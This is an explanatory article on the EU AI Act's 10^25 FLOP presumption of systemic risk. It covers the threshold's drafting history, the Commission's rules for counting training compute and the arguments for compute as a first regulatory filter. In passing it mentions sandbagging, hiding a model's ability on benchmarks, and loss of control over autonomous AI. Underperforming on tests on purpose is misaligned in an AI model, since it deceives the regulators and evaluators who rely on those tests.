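# Scientists' positions on the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP presumption of systemic risk

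## What the presumption says and where the number came from

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Negotiators reached a deal on it in December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or education, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, regardless of how they are later used. Companies that offer the most advanced of these models have extra duties, because the Act treats such models as a source of "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer.

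The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, offered to collaborate closely with companies, especially those that had signed its code of practice, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That grace period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now enforce the rules with fines, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. The threshold may change, since a footnote in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". Researchers disagree about where to set it, and some doubt that regulators should be counting operations at all.

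### From a general-purpose model to systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, cites a rule of thumb from the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) that a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission's later guidelines translate this into a rough threshold of 10^23 operations of training compute, combined with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a hundred times that threshold. Every provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model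 and places it on the EU market, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most must also keep technical documentation, though open-source providers can be exempt.

The stricter tier depends in part on the term "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model could meet it this year and fall short three years from now without changing, because the most advanced models had improved. The 10^25 figure stays fixed until the Commission amends it.

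Article 3(65), which gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes in full, then defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the many products other companies build on a model. The Commission's examples are easier access to chemical or biological weapons and unintended problems in controlling autonomous models, but the definition covers much more than catastrophic risks. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, the signatories wrote that the negotiated agreement was "crystal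 clear" that risks to fundamental rights belong on the list.

Article 51(1), reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, gives two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk tier. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The second is designation, in which the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The presumption in Article 51(2) applies only to the first. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and no one has to run a benchmark first.

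Article 55 places four duties on providers of models classified as having systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack, including theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the lighter duties for ordinary general-purpose models, but not from these.

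### What 10^25 FLOP amounts to, and what a presumption does

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. The Act counts the total over a model's training. Chip makers advertise a similar-looking figure, operations per second, which measures speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly a thousand such chips a year, and in practice longer, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

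Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run at the threshold costs about 7 million dollars, while the European Commission, relying on the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost at tens of millions of euros. The estimates differ partly because Heim and Koessler exclude staff and all earlier experiments. They count only rented chip time for the final large run, at a rental price they call optimistic. On either estimate, most universities and small firms could not have afforded such a run in 2023, but a large technology company easily could.

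A legal presumption lets a fact that is easy to establish stand in for one that is hard to establish, until somebody shows otherwise. Many legal systems, for example, presume that a husband is the father of a child born during the marriage. In Article 51(2), the easy fact is the number of operations used to train a model, and the hard one is whether the model matches the most advanced models in the world. Without the presumption, the Commission would have to establish the hard fact for each model, possibly against the resistance of a company that knows the model far better than any official does. With it, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, and if the provider thinks its model is an exception, it has to make that case.

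The threshold therefore determines who has to make the case about a model's risk. A model above it may turn out to be harmless, and the Act does not bar a model from the market for exceeding it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. The threshold was never meant to measure danger, though much public criticism treats it that way. Critics would do better to ask whether the number of operations used to train a model is a good enough reason to require a company to evaluate it and assess its risks.

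### How 10^25 entered the text

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, came to the final negotiations with different designs. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose AI *systems*, with the Commission free to adjust the requirements later. Parliament wanted the law itself to set requirements for the underlying "foundation models". In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly displaced both designs with a call for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed this call to pressure from the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral. It prompted open letters of protest from AI scientists.

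The best first-hand record of the threshold's origin is a note that the Council's Spanish Presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November. The note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), already contains most of the final rules: the definition of high-impact capabilities almost word for word, the presumption, the provider's right to argue for an exception, and the Commission's power to designate models. But it sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure in the law. The Presidency also proposed a second presumption, based on reach, which would have covered any model that at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union could access, however little compute its training took.

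The compute threshold and the role of market reach both changed within ten days. The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft of 6 December, included market reach in its definition of systemic risk. The trilogue, the closed-door meeting at which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a law's final text, began that afternoon. According to Agence Europe, the negotiators had dealt with foundation models by the time they broke off 22 hours later, at one o'clock the next day, and Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the codes of conduct. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing the news site Euractiv, reported that models above 10^25 FLOP would be classified automatically. The number of business users had become one of several criteria in an annex that the AI Office would weigh when considering whether to designate a model.

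No negotiator or official appears to have published the reason the threshold dropped by a factor of ten. The Presidency's covering note describes its own threshold but does not justify the figure, and the public explanations after the deal gave little detail. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting from a Commission press conference that December, reported that officials had chosen the criterion to include important generative models but had apparently not discussed whether it covered any existing one. The Commission told the journalists that companies were "best placed to make this assessment" and that nobody had written the rules with certain companies in mind. Its later question-and-answer page gives the aim as capturing "the most advanced models" but does not explain why the threshold is 10^25.

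The most likely explanation for the threshold is GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. OpenAI did not disclose its training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the final threshold and a fifth of the Presidency's. At 10^26, the presumption would probably have covered no model then on the market, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to the most advanced models on record. At 10^25, it covered GPT-4 and very few others. Two days after the deal, Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, counted GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and one or two others above the threshold, and objected that it was too high. In the press, Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, also presented the deal as a set of rules for ChatGPT and GPT-4. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the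 Commission's stated aim.

The discarded figure of 10^26 also had a precedent in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting threshold at that level and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Presidency may have borrowed the number, though its covering note does not mention the order. Clark (2024) observed in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a company over either threshold could expect to spend a lot of time with government agencies. The American order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to inform the government about a model, share its safety test results and report how they secured it. The European law has a lower threshold but imposes heavier duties, requiring companies to assess the risks and reduce them. The tenfold gap between the thresholds represents only about twenty months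 of growth in training compute, based on Heim and Koessler's estimate that it grows roughly fourfold a year.

That growth has since overtaken the EU threshold too. The presumption covered perhaps three or four models when lawmakers agreed on it, but it now covers a good part of the industry. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

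### Two links, and who disputes them

The presumption treats compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article in JOLT Digest, the online companion to Harvard's law and technology journal, explains the regulators' reasoning that the operation count approximates how advanced a model is, and that advanced general abilities may bring hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Heim and Koessler accept both correlations but call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because neither correlation is perfect and the errors add up.

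Article 51(2) presumes only that compute implies capability. Article 51(1) makes the step from capability to risk by putting every model with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk tier, whether or not anyone has identified a harm it could do. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for what nobody yet knows about these models. The drafting history gives this view some support, since the Presidency's text of November 2023 justified the tier on the ground that a model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when it is developed and released.

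The people who argue about the threshold fall roughly into four camps, which focus on different links between compute and risk. The first camp is scientists who fear a catastrophe, above all loss of control. The best known are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They care most about the step from capability to risk, and they see a compute line as useful insofar as it brings the most capable models under scrutiny before something goes wrong.

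Compute-governance researchers, including Heim and Koessler, study computing power as a means of regulating AI. They defend the threshold as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, with safety measures chosen later, on better evidence. Machine-learning critics dispute the link between compute and capability. The most prominent, Sara Hooker, questioned in 2024 whether training compute tracks risk at all and warned that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete.

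The last camp would regulate the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes this dispute during the negotiations. One side wanted the law to apply only to products on the market, while the other wanted it to cover the whole production chain and treat the foundation model as a kind of wholesale component, by analogy with telecoms. The first side thinks a model's capability is a poor guide to risk until someone uses the model, and a more accurate count of its training operations would not change their minds.

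## How training compute is counted

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. The arithmetic is simple for most models. Deciding which computation counts as "training" is harder, because a finished model is produced in several stages, and for some models that decision determines whether the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

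### Estimating from the model's design

Language models learn by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token the computer runs a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve that prediction. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the computer has to trace the error both to the parameters and to the intermediate results that one layer hands to the next. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

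C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C ≈ 6PD for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Repeated tokens count each time. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trains a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which is small unless the model processes very long texts at once.

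Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. Digital Magazin's *Neu* gives the same figure and attributes it to the Austrian regulator RTR.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, has more parameters than Llama, 671 billion in total, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Its designers divided much of the network into smaller sub-networks, the experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. Only about 37 billion parameters are active on any one token. The others sit idle and cost no operations, so P has to be the number of active parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

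6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, or six times the threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but only for dense models. For neural networks in general, it multiplies the number of passes by the operations in a full pass, so only active parameters count.

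Both results cover only pre-training, the large first run on a broad body of data. The Act counts more than pre-training, so the totals under the Act are somewhat higher. The difference doesn't matter for Llama. DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute on the later stages as on pre-training for its model to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### Estimating from the hardware

A developer can also start from its chips:

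C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which can each perform 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

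Utilisation is the least certain input. If the chips in this example had reached 35% of their peak, the total would fall to about 4.6 × 10^23. The example also shows that the two methods can give very different results. The model has a billion parameters, so by the first formula it would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach the Commission's total, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. Either the chips ran well below half their peak speed, or the published hours covered more than ordinary training passes. A developer can check its own logs, but an outsider with only a published number of chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of several.

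Providers may use either method, or their own, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. They count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to the faster, lower-precision arithmetic of newer chips does not lower the total. With a 30% margin, the true figure behind a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be just over the threshold. But at the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Heim and Koessler cite, 30% is about ten weeks of growth, and for that reason they regard the exact details of measurement as "not critical". An error of this size matters only for a model near the threshold. What the provider includes in the count can change the total much more.

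### What the Commission includes and leaves out

Under Recital 111, the "cumulative" compute in Article 51(2) covers work intended to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset. The European Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives no exhaustive list of what counts because, it says, the methods are too varied and change too fast.

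If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it could not have picked the ten without the rest. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If the same model generates the samples and is trained on them, and all are equally long, generating 100 takes more than three times as much compute as training on ten.

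Several other kinds of computation stay out of the total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming, which test a model without improving it;
- experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them, including failed attempts at synthetic data;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers;
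- training the "parent" in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The exclusion for distillation seems inconsistent with the Commission's rule on reusing a model's weights, its learned parameters. A developer that builds on an existing model's weights must add the compute used to train them, but a developer that trains a new model on the existing model's outputs does not have to, though it must still count the compute used to generate the outputs if they are not public. Suppose a company spends 10^26 FLOP training a large model and then 10^24 training a small one to imitate it. The small model's total includes the full 10^26 if it starts from the large model's weights, but may stay near 10^24 if it learns only from the outputs, even though much of its ability comes from the larger run.

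To decide whether a model is general-purpose, a developer compares a narrower count, only the compute that directly updated the parameters, with a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission chose this figure by looking at models with around a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models in its original sample, which universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover. The threshold is only an indicator. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it competently does a wide range of tasks.

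None of these counting rules binds providers, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that counts differently should expect to defend its method.

The European Commission's download page dates its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) to 18 July 2025. A law firm's update on Mondaq (2026) dates guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules to 18 July 2026, which raises the question of whether the 2025 text is still current. The firm probably got the year wrong, since the day and month match and no revised text appears to have come out.

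### When a company must notify, and who counts as the provider

The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before training does. Large runs need chips and budgets set aside well in advance, so the Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks run from that point. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it.

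A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the model's training compute. The Commission treats all work on a model after the start of the main training run, including updates after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that enters the market at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later through further training. Recital 111 refers only to work done "prior to deployment", so a provider might contest counting compute used after release. The Commission's reading makes more practical sense, since otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by releasing a model early and doing much of the training afterwards.

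Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The limit is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The limit is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, so a modification of the Llama model would have to exceed the systemic-risk threshold by itself before the firm became a provider.

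In its general FAQ, the European Commission says that most fine-tuning will stay below the limit and that a firm above it need document only its own changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one also has high-impact capabilities, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the stricter tier's duties. Heim and Koessler's figures suggest that this would be rare if past practice continues. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and the most they found was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify for now and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

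A firm that fine-tunes a model but does not know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, must use a substitute limit for its own compute. This limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the lower substitute is about one-eightieth of the true limit, so a firm that does only modest fine-tuning could become a provider because the original developer did not disclose its compute.

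There also seems to be a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. The second company does not count as a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute, and the first company did not do the extra training. Neither would have to notify under the wording of the guidelines. The same could happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third figure is only indicative and it has promised to consider each case individually.

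### Should later training count?

Heim and Koessler would avoid much of this complexity by counting only pre-training compute. They point out that the presumption rests on scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, and that these laws describe pre-training, so a threshold on cumulative compute has no empirical basis. They also argue that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter, and that developers do it so often, frequently to other companies' models, that re-measuring every version would be a heavy burden for little gain.

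The one-third rule has since removed most of the burden on other companies. The claim about size was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on how developers divide their budgets, and reinforcement learning can make it false. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. At scale, this takes a lot of computation, much of it to generate attempts that the developer then discards.

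A model might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning. If the developer trains on one in every six tokens the model generates, then by the arithmetic above, generating the attempts takes twice as much compute as learning from them. The reinforcement learning therefore uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP for generation and 2 × 10^24 FLOP for updates.

| What counts | Pre-training | Generating attempts | Updating parameters | Total | Presumption applies? |
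|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only (Heim and Koessler) | 6 × 10^24 | – | – | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| All training, without generated data | 6 × 10^24 | – | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| All training (Commission) | 6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission's row involves some interpretation, because the counting rules do not mention reinforcement learning. Recital 97, which the Commission quoted in the consultation paper available from Open Future (2025), lists it among the ways of training a general-purpose model. The updates clearly count because they change the parameters directly. The model's attempts fit the description of synthetic data that is not public, and if they are treated as such, discarded attempts count too. The compute used to train a reward model does not count, and the guidelines leave open whether a provider must include the compute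 used to run one to grade the attempts.

If only pre-training counted, this model would look the same as one with no reinforcement learning, and a developer could stay under the threshold by moving its budget from pre-training to later stages. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that pre-training might become "less crucial" to a model's final capabilities. They would have regulators account for later improvements when choosing the threshold and when testing the finished model. That works if later training adds a similar share to every model, but works badly if the share is 1% for one developer and 100% for another.

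The objection based on scaling laws is harder to dismiss, because the Commission's total counts an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training, though the two may add quite different amounts of capability. Even so, the broader count reflects the developer's second large investment in the model, and some imprecision about how much capability that investment added is acceptable in a rule meant to select models for closer examination.

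The middle row of the table shows the result of accepting a practical objection that a developer might raise, that nobody can isolate the compute used to produce synthetic data. The objection is strong for data that a company builds up over months, filters with several models and uses in more than one product. The guidelines do not explain how to divide that compute between models, so two honest providers could reach different totals. The objection is much less convincing for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its attempts during the training run itself and the developer knows which chips it has assigned to the job. Leaving those attempts out would require more bookkeeping than counting them, and would also take the model in the example back below the threshold. The better remedy would be a rule for dividing shared compute, with the 30% margin to cover the remaining uncertainty.

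### What outsiders can check

The Llama and DeepSeek calculations are possible only because both companies published the sizes of their models and training data. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, rarely publish these figures. Digital Magazin notes that totals for Gemini-class models, like the one for GPT-4, are estimates. Any total for a closed frontier model of 2026 is also an outsider's inference from things like chip purchases, prices or benchmark scores, unless the developer confirms it.

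Even if a developer published its model's parameter count and number of training tokens, outsiders could calculate only the pre-training compute. To reproduce the cumulative count, they would also need to know how much synthetic data the company generated and discarded, how long its reinforcement learning ran, and whose weights it started from. Companies treat much of this as a trade secret. The AI Office can ask them for it, and expects its technical discussions with companies to intensify, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Disagreements over what belongs in the total are therefore likely to be settled in private, and researchers who want to test how well the threshold works must rely on estimates for many of the models it was meant to cover.

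## The case for compute as a first filter

Researchers who defend the threshold start from the finding that language models' errors shrank at a predictable rate as developers trained larger models on more data. An official who knows only the size of a training run therefore knows something about the model it will produce. The defenders do not claim that the official knows much, and most of their argument concerns what a regulator may reasonably do with this information.

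### Why researchers expected compute to predict capability

A language model in training gives a probability to every possible next token, and its "loss" measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that actually follows. Researchers usually measure loss on text they have kept out of the training data, so a model can't score well by memorising. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as training compute grows. In the simplest form it falls as a power of compute:

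L ≈ A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A is a constant that depends on the model's design and data. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute increases. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who published an influential set of scaling laws in 2020, found an exponent of about 0.05. At that value, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A hundred times as much compute lowers the loss by 21%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

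On the scaling curve, every tenfold increase in training compute reduces loss by the same proportion, so loss doesn't change abruptly at 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP differ in expected loss by about 1%, although the presumption covers only the second. The curve assumes that developers increase parameters and data together, because increasing only one brings diminishing returns.

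The scaling law has predicted loss well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reports that OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss very accurately. But loss is a model's average error over all kinds of text, whereas regulators want to know what the model can do. The scaling law for loss does not show which skills a model will acquire or when.

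Arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is the standard example of what researchers call an "emergent" capability. Small versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP the score jumped well above chance, and it kept rising with scale. Heim and Koessler also point to tasks on which performance fell as models got larger, though on some of them it rose again in even larger models.

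Some researchers think the jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and only counts as solved if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the task about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it solves about 35%, and at 99% about 90%, so the score jumps even though the skill improves gradually. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, whom Pistillo and colleagues quote, reply that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a maths answer is either right or wrong and a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. The same is true of a cyberattack that fails if one step fails. The jump would still surprise a regulator, even if a researcher with a finer measure could have predicted it.

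David Owen of Epoch AI concluded in January 2024 that overall capability, averaged over many tasks, is predictable with scale, while performance on individual tasks varies a great deal. Compute is therefore decent evidence that a model is among the most capable general models of its time, but poor evidence that it can do a particular dangerous thing, such as helping someone culture a pathogen. The presumption needs only the first kind of evidence, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

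Even for comparing models with each other, compute is a rough measure. Heim and Koessler say that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in compute would. A model at 10^24 FLOP with excellent post-training could then match one at 10^25 with none. But they argue that the gains probably have a limit and that some techniques work better on larger models, so a model is unlikely to catch up with one pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute. This is plausible when companies have similar methods and budgets, but less so when their spending on reinforcement learning differs widely.

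### Why compute is convenient for a regulator

Heim and Koessler list five practical advantages of training compute besides its link to capability and risk, and much of their case depends on these advantages. They matter because even a good predictor of risk can make a bad legal trigger if officials cannot obtain it in time or companies can easily manipulate it.

Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate easily. Benchmarks go out of date, and the quality of training data has too many dimensions for one number. Parameters are as easy to count, but a developer can change their number without changing the model's abilities much, for example by pruning the less useful ones or dividing a network into experts. The Commission's counting rules have made compute harder to calculate, since a provider must now track discarded synthetic data and the history of any weights it reuses. Compute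 is easiest to calculate under the count Heim and Koessler prefer, which stops at pre-training.

A company also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and knows the amount more exactly before it ends. If it books tens of thousands of chips, it has to estimate how long it will need them. It can therefore secure its systems before the run starts. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then its weights could be stolen. Capability forecasts might be available earlier, but forecasters disagree widely. For a regulator who wants precautions in place during training, having an early estimate is probably the strongest reason to use compute.

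Outsiders can partly check a developer's compute figure. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has a record of how many it used and for how long, and an inspector can read that record without seeing the model's design or data. This works less well when a developer owns its data centres, because no independent company holds the record. An inspector also can't tell from a chip log which operations trained the model and which went into failed experiments, which the Commission leaves out of the total. The log of a whole project therefore gives an upper limit on the compute that counts, which is enough to clear a model well below the threshold but may not be enough when the logged total is close to it.

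A developer that uses less compute to avoid the threshold gets a weaker model, given the same design and training method. A benchmark is easier to cheat, since a company can make a model underperform on the test while it keeps the ability, a practice known as sandbagging. Pistillo and colleagues note that a company might still get around a compute threshold by combining the outputs of several models that each fall below it, outsourcing part of the work, or moving to a country with looser rules. Moving would not help much against the EU Act, which applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market.

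Heim and Koessler see better algorithms, such as one that reaches the same capability with half the compute, as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters for judging whether a company has behaved honestly, but it doesn't affect coverage, because an equally capable model falls below the threshold either way.

Finally, the compute a developer uses rises with its resources. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption. This protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continues, the run they priced at 7 million dollars in 2024 will cost about 1 million in 2030. Cheaper chips bring smaller developers under the rules without making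 a model above the threshold more dangerous. Raising the threshold to spare them means accepting more risk.

Other measures track risk more closely but lack most of these advantages. One is "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. To calculate it, a regulator would have to choose a performance measure, and researchers have not agreed on one. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

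### What compute might mean in court

Pistillo and colleagues make the legal case for compute as a first filter. They list nearly the same advantages as Heim and Koessler, which is unsurprising because Heim co-authored both works. They add the question of what compute could mean to a court or public agency that has no threshold to apply.

Their main example is American negligence law, where liability depends partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Because scaling laws are public knowledge, a developer that trains a much larger model than before could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect greater abilities, or more interest from thieves and other criminals. Compute might also show what a company owed under its own promises. Several developers have published policies that commit them to stronger security as their models become more capable. If one of them failed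 to provide it, a court hearing a negligence or false advertising claim could treat the size of the training run as evidence of the security the policy required.

Pistillo and colleagues are suggesting how judges might reason, and they cite no judgment that relied on training compute. They acknowledge that American courts have rarely held anyone liable for defective software. In the cases they imagine, courts would weigh compute alongside the model's abilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people used it. Article 51(2) gives compute much more weight, but a provider whose model crosses the threshold takes on duties rather than having to pay damages.

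The article lists three weaknesses of compute thresholds: compute is an imprecise sign of risk, companies may find ways around the threshold, and the industry has no standard method of counting compute. Careful drafting can address some of these weaknesses, for instance by adding other criteria and letting a regulator update the figure. Christoph Winter, another co-author, was blunter in a paper with Charlie Bullock. They expect any well-specified compute rule to become both too broad and too narrow soon after it takes effect.

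### Examining too many models or missing one

Other laws use rough numbers in the same way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether contamination exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. Heim and Koessler want to use compute this way, as an "initial filter" that separates the few models worth examining from the many that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm.

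Any such filter will send some harmless models for examination and let some dangerous ones through. Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to examine a harmless one.

Suppose ten models are above 10^26 FLOP, two of them dangerous; 40 are between 10^25 and 10^26, one of them dangerous; and 500 are between 10^24 and 10^25, one of them dangerous. Examining a harmless model counts as a loss of one unit, and examination always reveals a dangerous one. The last three columns give the total loss from both mistakes if missing a dangerous model counts as a loss of 10, 100 or 1,000 units.

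| Threshold | Harmless models examined | Dangerous models missed | Total cost (miss = 10) | Total cost (miss = 100) | Total cost (miss = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 | 2 | **28** | 208 | 2,008 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 47 | 1 | 57 | **147** | 1,047 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 546 | 0 | 546 | 546 | **546** |

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as examining a harmless one, 10^26 FLOP is the best of the three thresholds. If it is a hundred times as bad, 10^25 is best, and if it is a thousand times as bad, 10^24 is best. The best threshold changes at ratios of 39 and 499 because officials must examine 39 harmless models to find the one dangerous model between 10^25 and 10^26, and 499 to find the one between 10^24 and 10^25.

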